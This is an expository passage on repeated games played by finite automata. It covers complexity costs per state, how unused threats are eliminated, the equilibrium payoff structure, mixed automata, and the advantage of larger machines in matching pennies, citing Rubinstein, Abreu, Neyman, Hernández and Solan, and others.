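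Suppose each signal is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and a correct guess is worth 1. Reading one signal raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.7. Stopping after a second signal is no better, since that signal either agrees with the first or cancels it. The agent could instead read until one answer leads by two signals, which raises the chance to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845, but takes 3.45 signals on average. The extra 0.145 requires 2.45 more signals on average, so reading on is worthwhile only if each signal lowers the agent's payoff by less than about 0.059.

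At a cost of 0.06 the agent reads one signal and stops, even if the next nine would all have pointed the other way. An observer who assumed that the agent had absorbed all ten would think it irrationally attached to first impressions. Someone who starts out 80 per cent sure of either answer reads nothing at this cost, so two people with opposite convictions can have the same evidence available and never come closer to agreeing.

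*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) gives the same explanation of first impressions and lets the agent be unsure what a machine will output or how complex its computation will be. Halpern and Pass, like Rubinstein, leave out the work of finding the best machine, which they consider reasonable for people with enough experience of the problem.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their framework hardly restricts behaviour by itself, and that the restrictions come from the particular complexity costs one assumes. A theorist with enough freedom to choose those costs could make almost any choice look optimal, so an explanation of this kind needs evidence for them. *Complexity and Procedural Choice* reports an experiment that varied the cost directly. The subjects chose repeatedly between options and learned from the results, and the optimal rule required them to keep track of a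 moderate number of states. Most used simpler rules with fewer states and often earned less. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the most complex, optimal rules. This is good evidence that keeping track of states had held them back, at least in simple laboratory tasks.

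## When every state has a small cost: equilibria of infinitely repeated games

In a repeated game, unlike in a decision made alone, dropping a state to save effort can change how an opponent should play. Rubinstein studied this effect in his 1986 model of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players have lexicographic preferences: they care first about their long-run average payoff and then about keeping their machine small. The second concern represents a tiny deduction from the player's payoff in every round for each state in the machine, whether or not play ever reaches that state.

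### Two grim machines

No machine averages more than 3 against grim, but a player can drop grim's unused defecting state and still average 3. Two grim machines are therefore not a Nash equilibrium of the machine game, and neither are two copies of tit for tat, for the same reason. The table shows the replies after player 1 drops the state.

| Change | Player 1's machine | Player 2's machine | Averages |
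|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | grim | grim | 3, 3 |
| Player 1 drops a state | always cooperate | grim | 3, 3 |
| Player 2 replies | always cooperate | always defect | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 replies | always defect | always defect | 1, 1 |

Only the last pair is an equilibrium, because each player earns the most possible against a constant defector and uses a machine with one state, the fewest a machine can have.

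A player who drops the punishing state ignores how the opponent might respond. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, proposed a more cautious rule, under which players simplify only if nobody could then earn more by changing strategy. In a "lean equilibrium", each strategy earns the most possible against the other, and this would no longer hold if either player switched to a simpler strategy. Two grim machines form a lean equilibrium because the only one-state machine that earns 3 against grim always cooperates, and the other player would abandon grim to exploit it. Chen also proved that every equilibrium under lexicographic preferences is lean, so the cautious rule keeps all of those equilibria and adds others.

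This caution is reasonable only if the opponent can find out about the missing state and react. In the machine game, both players choose once and at the same time, so player 1 cannot change player 2's choice by dropping a state. Chen's model is closer to the case of a firm whose rivals will soon hear that it has closed its legal department.

### Why both machines have the same size

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, worked out what every equilibrium of the machine game must look like. Their structural results do not require lexicographic preferences, only that a player prefers a higher payoff when the number of states is the same, and fewer states when the payoff is the same.

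The analysis starts from the fact that a player who faces a machine with m states never needs more than m states. The opponent's machine can be drawn as a diagram in which two arrows lead out of each state, one for each action the player can take, and each arrow is labelled with the player's payoff from that action. When the player also uses a finite machine, play follows the arrows and ends in a loop, so the player's long-run average payoff is the average around the loop.

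A loop that passes through the same place twice consists of two smaller loops, and at least one of them has an average at least as high as the whole loop's. So some loop that visits each place at most once is as good as any other loop. The player can take the shortest route to the best such loop and then repeat it forever. The route and the loop together visit each place at most once, so a machine with one state for each place visited is enough. Hernández and Solan describe the player's task as a Markov decision problem, a standard problem in which one decision-maker moves among states and can do best by following a fixed rule for each state.

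Against the four-state machine that punishes for three rounds and then forgives, for example, a player who always cooperates keeps the machine in its cooperating state and averages 3. A player who always defects sends it through all four states and averages (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. The best reply keeps the machine in its cooperating state, so it needs only one state.

Both machines in an equilibrium therefore have the same number of states. If player 1's machine had more states than player 2's, player 1 could earn at least as much with a machine no larger than player 2's, and would prefer the smaller machine. The same holds with the players reversed. The argument requires two players. With three, the sizes may differ, because each player faces two machines whose combined state can take more values than either machine has states.

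This also weakens the objection that a player with lexicographic preferences would move to a much larger machine for one extra cent. In a two-player equilibrium, no larger machine would earn more, because a machine no larger than the present one can already earn the maximum. For the same reason, Muhammad and Joseph could prove that every equilibrium with a fixed positive charge per state is also an equilibrium under lexicographic preferences.

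### Why no state recurs within a cycle

In equilibrium, play reaches every state of both machines at least once, since a player would delete an unused state. Rubinstein also proved that neither machine enters the same state twice within one cycle.

Suppose player 1's machine returns to an earlier state after h rounds, before the pair of machines has completed its cycle. Player 2 could repeat its own actions from those h rounds forever, and player 1's machine would pass through the same states each time.

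- If those rounds paid player 2 more than the average of the whole cycle, player 2 would gain by repeating them.
- If they paid less, the other rounds of the cycle would pay more than the average, and player 2 would gain by repeating those.
- So they pay exactly the average, and player 2 can earn it with h states.

But player 2's machine has more than h states, because it has passed through h + 1 different states by the earliest such return. Player 2 would therefore switch to the smaller machine, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

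This proof lets player 2 switch machines during play. Rubinstein and Abreu obtained a similar structure when players choose only at the start. Each machine then has opening states, which occur once at the beginning, and cycle states, which occur once in every cycle. In between there may be rounds in which the machines already use their cycle states but have not yet settled into the cycle.

### Why the players' actions match

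Because each state has a cost, equilibrium also rules out states that a player keeps only to count rounds. In the four-round cycle that illustrated the folk theorem, with average payoffs of 3.25 and 2.25, only player 1 ever defects, in the last round. Player 2 plays C in all four rounds and has four states only to track when player 1's defection is due. One cooperating state that ignores player 1 would produce the same play, so this cycle is not an equilibrium.

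Sometimes a player can let the opponent do the counting. Consider a cycle of three rounds, each worth 7/3 to both players on average.

| Round of the cycle | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's state | Player 1's state after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | a | x |
| 2 | C | D | b | x |
| 3 | D | C | e | e |

Player 1 uses two cooperating states, a and b, to know when to defect. But player 2's defection in round 2 shows that player 1's turn to defect comes next. So player 1 can merge a and b into one state, x, which plays C. The machine stays in x while player 2 cooperates and moves to e when player 2 defects. Play is the same with one fewer state. Rubinstein describes this as relying on the "free" service that the opponent provides by changing action.

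The trick works whenever one player repeats an action in two rounds of a cycle and the other does not. The first player can merge the states for those two rounds and let the other player's action determine the next state. In equilibrium, therefore, whenever one player repeats an action in the cycle, the other player also repeats theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cycle can contain only the outcomes (C, C) and (D, D), or only (C, D) and (D, C).

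This result depends on the game's action labels. Suppose player 2 can cooperate with either the left or the right hand for the same payoffs, and player 1 can see which hand it is. Player 1's machine can then punish player 2 for not using the left hand in the first three rounds of the four-round cycle and the right hand in the fourth. Now player 2 has to count, because player 1's defection comes too late to show when to change hands. The general form of the theorem, as Hernández and Solan state it, covers any matched play that gives both players more than their security levels. The averages 3.25 and 2.25 therefore become possible again, although the extra action doesn't change anyone's payoff.

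### Which payoffs remain

Rubinstein and Abreu found that all equilibrium payoffs under lexicographic preferences lie on two "diagonals". One is the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3), which contains the long-run averages of cycles of (C, C) and (D, D). The other is the line from (0, 4) to (4, 0), which contains the long-run averages of cycles of (C, D) and (D, C). Only the part of this second line between (1, 3) and (3, 1) gives both players at least their security level.

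| What players choose between | Outcomes in the cycle | Long-run averages in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Machines whose states are free | any | the four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1) |
| Machines whose states have a tiny cost | (C, C) and (D, D) | the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) |
| Machines whose states have a tiny cost | (C, D) and (D, C) | the line from (1, 3) to (3, 1), without its ends |

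The ends of the last line are excluded because a player who averages only 1 with two or more states would rather use one state and always defect. A region with an area of 5⅓ has shrunk to two lines. The region may shrink less in other games. If each player has three actions, matching pairs them into three outcomes, whose averages can fill a triangle.

Steady cooperation is the best symmetric outcome, and its payoff of (3, 3) can still be reached in equilibrium, though not with two grim machines.

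### Defecting first in order to cooperate

To keep a punishing state, a player has to use it. A two-state machine can do this by starting in its punishing state, where it plays D until the opponent plays D. It then switches to C. If the opponent plays D while the machine is playing C, the machine returns to the punishing state. The table gives the opponent's payoffs against this machine.

| Opponent | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Long-run average |
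|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the machine | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map of this machine gives an opponent only three loops: cooperating against C forever, going back and forth between the two states, and cooperating against D forever. The average payoffs are 3, 2.5 and 0, so no machine can earn more than 3 against it. The only machines with fewer than two states are the two constant ones, and both earn less than 3. Two copies of the machine are therefore a Nash equilibrium. Both defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on. The first round does not lower the long-run average, and with discounting the pair remains an equilibrium as long as each round counts for more than half as much as the one before.

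Muhammad and Joseph call the general version a "password machine". It starts with N defecting states and reaches its cooperating state only if the opponent defects N times in a row. To get the steady 3, an opponent must count those N rounds and then switch to cooperation, which takes N + 1 states. Hernández and Solan suggest that such an opening can be understood as a signal of strength.

Openings of this kind also support the other payoffs on the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3). For an average of 2, a machine can have two opening states that play D, followed by a cycle of one D state and one C state. Any unexpected action by the opponent sends the machine back to its first state. Two copies defect together three times and then alternate between (C, C) and (D, D). A player who always defects against this machine averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.75, which is less than 2.

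The order within the cycle matters. Suppose the C state came first in the cycle and the D state second. The second opening state and the cycle's D state would then be interchangeable, since both play D and lead to the C state if the opponent defects, so the player would merge them. With only three states left, always defecting would earn (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 against the machine, as much as the alternation does, and take a single state. So that pair is not an equilibrium.

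### When players can discard states during play

In all these equilibria, the opening states are not used again once the cycle begins. Two years before the joint paper, Rubinstein proposed a stricter solution called semi-perfect equilibrium. It requires that neither player would want to replace their machine at any round that play reaches, given that the other machine continues from its current state. Players cannot replace their machines during the game; the requirement only restricts which pairs of machines count as equilibria.

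The two-state machine fails the test in round 2. Both machines are then in their cooperating states, and each player would do just as well with the one-state cooperator. The D state is no longer needed but still costs money in every later round, so each player drops it. The remaining one-state cooperators can be exploited.

Muhammad and Joseph give a short proof that two machines that cooperate in every round are never in equilibrium. If either machine has several states, its player can replace it with the one-state machine that always cooperates and get the same payoff with fewer states. If both machines have only one state, each player gains by always defecting.

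Occasional cooperation fails too. Suppose two machines, each with two states, alternate between (C, C) and (D, D) without any opening. If player 1 defects when mutual cooperation is due, player 2's machine can punish this only by moving to its D state, where it was going anyway. Player 1 averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 by always defecting, compared with 2 in the cycle.

Rubinstein proved that longer cycles of (C, C) and (D, D) do not help. With no spare states, player 2's machine can respond to a defection only by jumping to some point in the cycle. We can treat every jump as a jump forward, since the cycle repeats. A jump deters player 1 only if the rounds it skips have a higher average payoff for player 1 than the whole cycle. Dropping any rounds of mutual defection from the end of this skipped stretch raises its average further and leaves a stretch that ends with a round of mutual cooperation.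 Player 1 must also be deterred from defecting in that round, so another stretch with an above-average payoff must follow it, and so on.

The cycle is finite, so this chain of stretches eventually returns to a point where one of them began. Between these two visits, the chain goes round the cycle a whole number of times, so its average payoff equals the cycle's. But every stretch in the chain has a higher average payoff than the cycle, which is a contradiction.

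The players can still take turns exploiting each other. Suppose that each machine has a receiving state, which plays D, and a giving state, which plays C. It moves from receiving to giving only after the opponent cooperates, and it always moves from giving to receiving. Player 1 starts by receiving and player 2 by giving. Play alternates between (D, C) and (C, D), and each player averages 2. Against such a machine, always defecting earns 1 and always cooperating earns 1.5, so a player needs both states to earn 2. If the opponent fails to give, the machine stays in the receiving state and keeps defecting, so it needs no extra state for punishment.

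The players need not take equal turns. If player 1 receives twice for every time player 2 does, their average payoffs are 8/3 and 4/3. Each player has to receive in more than a quarter of the rounds, since otherwise always defecting would be at least as good. Rubinstein's payoffs are each one lower than the standard ones. In standard payoffs, he showed that the stricter solution allows only (1, 1) and the pairs strictly between (1, 3) and (3, 1) that a repeating cycle can produce. Together the players then get at most 4 per round, compared with 6 if both cooperated.

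In this model, a threat survives only if the states that carry it out have another use. Rubinstein compared this with institutions, organisations and human abilities, which decline or disappear if people do not use them regularly. The comparison is suggestive, but he gave no examples, and the theorem assumes that an unused state costs as much as one in use. The model may not fit threats that cost nothing to keep in reserve, such as never dealing with someone again.

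### From free states to almost free ones

Rubinstein and Abreu found that even a tiny cost per state causes a "striking discontinuity" in strategies, in the course of play and in payoffs. The folk theorem holds when states are free, but with any positive cost only payoff pairs on the two lines remain.

If each state costs 0.01, a player can guarantee at least 0.99 by always defecting. No machine averages more than 4 before costs, so no player in an equilibrium uses more than 301 states. There are only finitely many machines with at most 301 states, so there are only finitely many equilibrium payoffs. Muhammad and Joseph use this argument to prove that any positive cost per state, however small, removes some of the payoffs that are possible when states are free.

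As the charge falls towards zero, larger machines become worthwhile and the equilibrium payoffs fill in the two lines, but they never spread into the rest of the region. The pair (3.25, 2.25) from the four-round cycle is an equilibrium pair when states carry no charge. With any positive charge, however small, no equilibrium pair is closer to it than (2.75, 2.75). Hernández and Solan recover the folk theorem by letting players choose their machines at random, so the gap exists only when each player has to pick a single machine.

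## Random machines and other costs: which results survive

Hernández and Solan point out that Rubinstein and Abreu's restriction on equilibrium payoffs depends on two assumptions: each player chooses one particular machine, and the number of states matters only when payoffs are equal. Hernández and Solan relaxed these assumptions separately and then together. In the table below, "matched play" means that each action of one player always goes with the same action of the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs from matched play lie on the two lines.

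| | Each player chooses one machine | Players may draw a machine at random |
|---|---|---|
| States only break ties | payoffs of matched play | in some games more than matched play; nobody knows the full set |
| Each state costs c, and c shrinks to zero | payoffs of matched play | every feasible pair strictly above the security levels |

As long as players choose single machines, a charge per state does not change the results if it is small enough that a player who switched to a smaller machine would lose more from punishment than they saved on states.

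### Drawing a machine at random

A mixed automaton is a lottery over ordinary machines of the same size. The player draws one machine before the first round and uses it throughout. Hernández and Solan measure complexity by the number of states in the machine drawn, not by the number of machines in the lottery. The lottery can also describe a population in which different people use different machines, with complexity counted separately for each person's machine.

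They use a game with three actions to show that lotteries can add equilibrium payoffs even when states only break ties.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With single machines, the equilibrium payoffs lie on one of two lines, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) or from (0, 0) to (3, 2). Suppose each player instead tosses a coin to choose a letter, A or B. The player's machine plays D for 10,000 rounds and then plays its own letter once. For the next 100 rounds it plays the opponent's letter, then it plays D once, and it repeats these 101 rounds forever. Any unexpected action sends it back to the start. If the two letters are the same, each player gets 1 in nearly every round, and if they differ, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2. The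 expected payoffs are just under (2, 1½), which is on neither line.

Each machine has 10,203 states, including 101 for each of the two letters the opponent might announce. Each play of the game leaves one of these two sets unused, but a player must choose the machine before learning which letter the opponent drew. A machine that could handle only one letter would fail half the time.

In any single play of this game, however, the long-run average payoffs are close to either (1, 1) or (3, 2), which single machines can also produce. The lottery's expected payoffs are only an average of these two outcomes. Hernández and Solan leave open which payoffs lotteries can support in general when states are free.

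### Hiding the states that an opponent could exploit

The larger change comes from combining lotteries with a charge of c per state. Hernández and Solan call a pair of payoffs an equilibrium pair if, as c goes to zero, there are equilibria whose payoffs approach it and in which each machine's total cost also goes to zero. They proved that every feasible pair that gives both players strictly more than their security levels is an equilibrium pair, as long as these pairs fill an area and not just a line. The security level here assumes that opponents cannot randomise their punishments.

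Their example in the prisoner's dilemma is the pair (7/6, 19/6), which lies on neither of the two lines. Play has three phases, whose lengths depend on a large number k.

- In the punishment phase, both players defect for k³ rounds.
- In the babbling phase, they cooperate for k rounds and defect for k rounds, do this k times over, and then cooperate for k + 1 rounds.
- In the regular phase, they repeat a six-round cycle forever: both defect once, both cooperate twice, and then player 1 cooperates three times while player 2 defects.

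The punishment phase comes first because players keep only the states they use. The machines can reuse states from the babbling phase in the regular phase. The babbling phase has a counterpart in the theory of games with a known last round.

Player 2's machine has three extra states for the first half of the cycle. For its three defections, it reuses three states from one of the defecting blocks of the babbling phase. If player 1 cooperates in one of these states, the machine jumps to the next of the three, or from the last to the start of the cycle. If player 1 defects, it continues through the block as in the babbling phase. In almost every other state, an unexpected action sends the machine back to its first state, which starts another k³ rounds of defection.

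Player 1 could exploit the three tolerant states, where the plan gives player 1 a payoff of 0. By defecting there, player 1 would get 1 and move the machine back into the babbling phase, where player 1 gets 3 in at least about half of the remaining rounds and 1 in the rest. Doing this in every cycle would give an average payoff of about 2 or more, compared with 7/6. But to stay in step with the babbling phase, player 1 must know which block the machine is in and how far through it.

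Player 2 hides this information by drawing the machine at random from about k/4 versions that reuse different states. All the versions play identically as long as player 1 follows the plan, so player 1 can't tell which one was drawn by watching. Hernández and Solan chose the versions so that, for any departure from the plan, at most one version fails to punish it. Player 1 uses the same method to hide which states its own machine reuses.

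If k is 1,000 and each state costs 3 × 10⁻¹¹, there are about 250 versions. Each machine has about a billion states and costs about 0.03 in total.

- A larger machine could guess which version the opponent has drawn. A guess is right with probability 1/250 and can raise the average payoff by less than 3, so it is worth less than 0.012. Each further guess takes about a billion more states, because the machine must count its way through another punishment while keeping track of the guesses that failed. These states cost about 0.03.
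- A smaller machine cannot follow the plan to the end, and all but one of the versions at most would punish it again and again. Player 1's average would fall from 7/6 to at most 1.024, a loss of about 0.14, to save no more than 0.03.

The construction fails when there is no charge for states. A player could then build a machine that tries all 250 possibilities, endures a punishment after each failure, and exploits the right one forever. The search would not lower the long-run average, because it ends after a finite number of rounds. With the charge above, the total for such a machine would be about 7.5, which is more than any payoff in the game.

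Hernández and Solan call their machines "outrageously large", since they use about a million states to come within 0.01 of a target payoff. It is hard to imagine people or firms playing this way, but the result refutes the general claim that a small cost of memory rules out unmatched play.

The theorem does not apply to matching pennies for a stake of 1. A player facing an opponent who cannot randomise wins every round, so each player's security level is 1. But the payoffs add up to 0, so no pair of payoffs gives both players more than 1. The proof also works only for two players, because a player with two opponents may need a different punishing action for each. Hernández and Solan do not know how to build a machine that uses all of these states in normal play.

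### Charging for something other than states

Rubinstein mentioned in 1986 that a measure of complexity might take the transition function into account. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, charged players for transitions as well as states, and found that in every remaining equilibrium the players play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in each round.

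A machine needs extra transitions to monitor its opponent. In Rubinstein and Abreu's equilibria, each action by one player is paired with a single action by the other, so a machine in a given state always meets the same action as long as play goes to plan. The transition for the other action serves only as a threat. A player can redirect it to the state that comes next in planned play. This leaves play unchanged and makes the machine simpler, because its next state no longer depends on the opponent's action. For example, the two-state machine that defects until its opponent defects, and then cooperates, becomes a machine that defects once and then cooperates forever. Once neither machine responds to the other, each player faces a fixed sequence of actions and does best to reply to each action separately.

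In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only permanent defection, with payoffs (1, 1). Other games allow more outcomes. For example, two friends who want to meet but prefer different cafés can alternate between them, because neither gains by going alone to the other café.

Eliaz (2003), in *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts*, also counts transitions, but applies the cost to a player's forecast of the opponent. He gives the example of an intelligence officer whose report on the enemy passes through many hands, so a complicated report may be garbled when it reaches the chief of staff. In his equilibrium, each machine is a best reply to the other, and no simpler forecast would lead either player to a reply that does equally well.

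Two grim machines pass this test in the prisoner's dilemma if the players are patient. Any simpler machine ignores its opponent, and the best reply to such a machine is to defect. A player therefore has to know about the threat to see why it should cooperate. Eliaz found that only two courses of play survive in this game, permanent cooperation and permanent defection. In the game of chicken, yielding is the best reply to an opponent who never yields, so a player can justify yielding with a simple forecast that the opponent never will. The only equilibria left in that game are sequences of one-shot equilibria in which one side yields.

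Some other costs give players no reason to drop unused threats. Hernández and Solan mention organisations that pay to grow but save nothing by shrinking, so such a player would not gain by dropping grim's punishing state. In a model by Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024), players pay when they change their action from one round to the next. Two players using grim then pay nothing, because neither ever changes action. In the four-round cycle with averages of 3.25 and 2.25, player 1 changes action twice per cycle, so a charge of 0.1 per change would lower player 1's average to 3.2.

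### Discounting and moves within a round

The restrictions on single machines still hold under discounting. In the discounted game, which Michele Piccione studied in 1992, both machines still have the same size and the players' actions still match from the opening rounds onwards. Hernández and Solan's theorem also holds if the players become increasingly patient as the charge falls, but their construction then requires very patient players. With k at 1,000, the opening lasts about a billion rounds. For the opening to carry only about 1 per cent of the total weight, each round must count for at least 0.99999999999 times as much as the one before.

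The order of moves within a round matters more. In 1993, Piccione and Rubinstein studied repeated games in which the players move in turn within each round. Suppose player 1 moves first in each round of the prisoner's dilemma and player 2 replies after seeing the move. Each state of player 2's machine now holds a plan for the round, such as "copy player 1". Cooperation then disappears in four steps.

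1. If player 2 gave different replies to the same move in two rounds, player 1 could merge the states for those rounds and let the reply determine the next state. So in equilibrium each move always gets the same reply.
2. Player 2 can give all of these replies with one state.
3. Both machines have the same size, so player 1's also has one state, and every round is the same.
4. If player 1 cooperated in every round, player 2 would do best to defect, and player 1 would then do better by defecting too.

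The argument assumes that a state that copies player 1 is no more complex than one that always defects. Under Muto's measure, which also counts responses to information within a round, copying is more complex.

### Allowing for mistakes

In all the models that eliminate unused threats, players ignore what would happen after a mistake. Kalai and Neme (1992), in *The Strength of a Little Perfection*, defined degrees of subgame perfection by how far strategies remain best replies after unexpected events. They found that any degree, however small, removes the difference between the results with free states and those with almost free states.

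For example, suppose two grim machines are full automata, which respond to both players' actions, so that one accidental defection by either player makes both defect forever. A player who had dropped the punishing state would keep cooperating after the accident and get 0 per round instead of 1. A player who takes accidents into account will therefore keep the state despite a tiny charge for it. Kalai and Neme also showed that strategies that react only to the opponent, such as tit for tat, cannot satisfy even a weak version of the requirement.

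*Little perfection and complexity* (Neme, 1993) extends the result to costs that include transitions. The full folk theorem again holds for the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players consider their payoffs after unexpected events before they try to simplify their strategies. Banks and Sundaram's elimination of cooperation therefore depends on players simplifying without regard to mistakes.

### Threats and payoffs

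The most robust part of the original conclusion is that players who benefit from using a simpler machine, and who ignore the possibility of mistakes, will not keep a punishing state that play never reaches. This holds whether they choose a single machine or a lottery over machines, and whether or not they discount future payoffs.

The restriction on payoffs is much less robust. In the prisoner's dilemma, it depends on each player choosing a single machine and on complexity costs that count only states. It also depends on the stage game. Lee and Sabourian (2004), in *Complexity and Efficiency in Repeated Games with Negotiation*, cite examples by Bloise of two-player games in which complexity costs remove none of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

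Complexity costs have a much stronger effect in Lee and Sabourian's own model. Two players take turns proposing a permanent division of a surplus, and they play a stage game in every round without an agreement. Without complexity costs, there are many equilibria, including some in which the players never agree. With any fixed positive cost per state, sufficiently patient players waste almost none of the available surplus in any subgame perfect equilibrium.

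## When one player has the larger machine

A cap on states can leave one player with a far larger machine than the other, whereas a penalty per state applies to both players equally. In the early 1950s engineers played tic-tac-toe on SEAC, an early American computer. The mathematician Alan Hoffman wondered what game theorists would make of a fair game that becomes unfair because programs limit the players. Hoffman described this to Neyman in 1983, and Neyman then asked how much larger a player's machine must be before the extra states help. Ben-Porath solved this problem in a master's thesis.

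The simplest test is matching pennies, in which a hider chooses heads or tails and a guesser tries to name the choice, for a stake of 1. If they play once, the hider does best to toss a fair coin, and the guesser is right half the time. Now suppose they play forever, using machines with at most n states for the hider and at most m for the guesser, where m is larger than n. Each player may draw a machine at random before the first round.

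The hider needs that random draw because a guesser who knew the hider's machine could copy it and win every round. Ben-Porath points out that, for this reason, games of pure conflict typically have no equilibrium in models where players cannot randomise, such as Kalai and Stanford's.

### A random cycle protects the smaller machine

Ben-Porath proved that the guesser's advantage disappears in the long run if both machines grow and the logarithm of m, the guesser's number of states, becomes negligible compared with n, the hider's number of states. A guesser with n² states, or even n¹⁰, therefore gains nothing in the limit. The hider can defend itself by tossing a coin n times and repeating the resulting sequence forever, whatever the guesser does. This takes n states, one for each toss.

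1. Suppose the guesser's machine begins a pass through the cycle in a particular state. Its guesses from there on follow a fixed strategy, and each is right with probability 1/2. The chance that it gets more than a share 1/2 + ε of the n tosses right is at most e^(−2ε²n).
2. By the second pass the machine has been through the whole cycle once, but its current state holds everything it has kept. No pass can therefore go better than a pass from the best of its m states.
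3. The chance that even one of the m states does better than 1/2 + ε is at most m × e^(−2ε²n). This is tiny when ln m is small compared with n.

By the same reasoning, the guesser is right in at most a fraction 1/2 + √(ln m / 2n) of rounds on average. The table applies this formula to a guesser with n² states.

| Hider's states | Guesser's states | Guesser is right at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 89% |
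| 1,000 | 1 million | 58% |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 51% |

The protection is weak with 20 states. An exact count of the chances lowers the first figure only to 83 per cent, and above about 22,000 states the formula gives no limit. Neyman shows that a bound of this kind also holds in games of any fixed length, and applies it to games with a known last round.

### Locking on to the smaller machine

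If the hider repeats a 20-round cycle, the guesser can remember the hider's last 20 moves and guess the one made 20 rounds earlier. After the first 20 rounds, every guess is right. Remembering 20 moves takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, which is why the threshold is exponential in the hider's size.

A hider's machine may also react to the guesser's moves, so it need not repeat a cycle. Neyman gives a strategy that works against any machine with n states. The guesser's machine consists of many blocks of n states. Each block contains n random guesses and a random return point. A wrong guess sends the machine to the next block, while n right guesses in a row send it back to the return point.

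As long as every guess is right, the hider's next state depends only on the current one. After 20 rounds, a 20-state machine must be in a state it has already visited in this block, so if the return point matches that state, the guesser wins every later round. Each block succeeds with probability at least 1/(20 × 2²⁰), or about one in 21 million. With 63 million blocks, which take 1.26 billion states, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent.

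In other games, the stronger player needs roughly |A|ⁿ states, where |A| is the weaker player's number of actions, to hold the weaker player to the pure-strategy maximin. This is the most a player can guarantee when the opponent foresees their action, and in matching pennies it is −1.

A guesser who wants certainty needs one fixed machine that, from some round on, wins every round against any hider with n states. Ben-Porath's construction goes through all the machines the hider might have and discards a candidate whenever a guess turns out wrong. Against a 20-state hider, this takes about 4.6 × 10⁶⁰ states. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, observed that the guesser only has to know the part of the hider's machine that operates while the hider is losing. For 20 states there are at most 42 million such parts, compared with about 10⁵⁹ machines. This reduces the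 size of the guesser's machine to 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n, or at most about 18 trillion states for n = 20.

Makarov also proved that about 2ⁿ states are necessary. There are 52,377 20-round cycles of heads and tails if we treat rotations as the same and leave out those that repeat a shorter cycle. To beat one of them forever, the guesser's machine must enter a matching loop of at least 20 states, and loops for different cycles cannot share states. To beat them all, it therefore needs at least 52,377 × 20 = 1,047,540 states, almost as many as the machine that remembers 20 moves.

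### Between the two regimes

Neyman's survey left open what happens when the larger machine is exponentially larger but still below the threshold. He conjectured that if m grows like 2^(θn), the value of the game converges for every rate θ with at most one exception, where it might jump. Neyman and Spencer's *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008) showed that the threshold is about kⁿ states, where k is the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions. The stronger player needs that many to predict the weaker player whatever the payoffs. If the weaker player has ten actions but the stronger has only two, 2ⁿ states are enough, because the stronger player only has to know which of its two actions is the right reply.

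They also showed that the guesser's success does not jump at the threshold. In matching pennies, a guesser with 1.999ⁿ states already wins almost as often as one with 2.001ⁿ. This result concerns large n, since for n = 20 the two sizes differ by only 2 per cent.

*Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* (Neyman, 2006) gives a formula for the value at every rate θ when the hider ignores the guesser's moves. The formula uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a random choice is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time has about half a bit. A guesser with 2^(θn) states can carry θn bits about the cycle from one pass to the next, or θ bits per toss. In matching pennies, the guesser's share of right guesses then equals the probability of the likelier side of a coin whose entropy is 1 − θ bits.

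| Guesser's states | Share of right guesses for large n |
|---|---|
| 2^(n/10) | 68% |
| 2^(n/2) | 89% |
| 2^(9n/10) | 98.7% |
| 2ⁿ | 100% |

Neyman still listed the general case, in which the weaker player's machine may react, as open.

### How long an unrestricted player needs

Even a guesser with unlimited states needs time to work out what the hider is doing. There are at most 2²⁰ × 20⁴⁰ machines with 20 states, or about 2¹⁹³. Suppose the guesser always picks the move that most of the machines fitting the play so far would make next. Each wrong guess then rules out at least half of those machines, so the guesser is wrong at most 192 times, which is under 2 per cent of a 10,000-round game.

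In general the number of errors is at most of the order of n log n, so an unrestricted player wins almost every round once the game is much longer than that. Neyman conjectured this in his survey, and Neyman and Okada report in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (2000) that they proved it. They count the bits of uncertainty in the hider's choice of machine, and this count is also at most a multiple of n log n.

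Neyman also conjectured the converse, that an unrestricted player gains nothing in games much shorter than n log n rounds. He and Spencer still described this as a conjecture in 2008. It holds for games of up to n rounds, because a hider with n states can then toss a coin for every round.

Neyman and Okada later limited the hider's randomness directly and left the opponent unrestricted. In matching pennies, their theorem implies that a hider with half a random bit per round does best to toss a fair coin in half the rounds and play predictably in the others. The guesser is then right 75 per cent of the time. If the hider instead spread the randomness evenly by tossing a biased coin in every round, the guesser could be right 89 per cent of the time.

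### Bounded recall, blind play and costs

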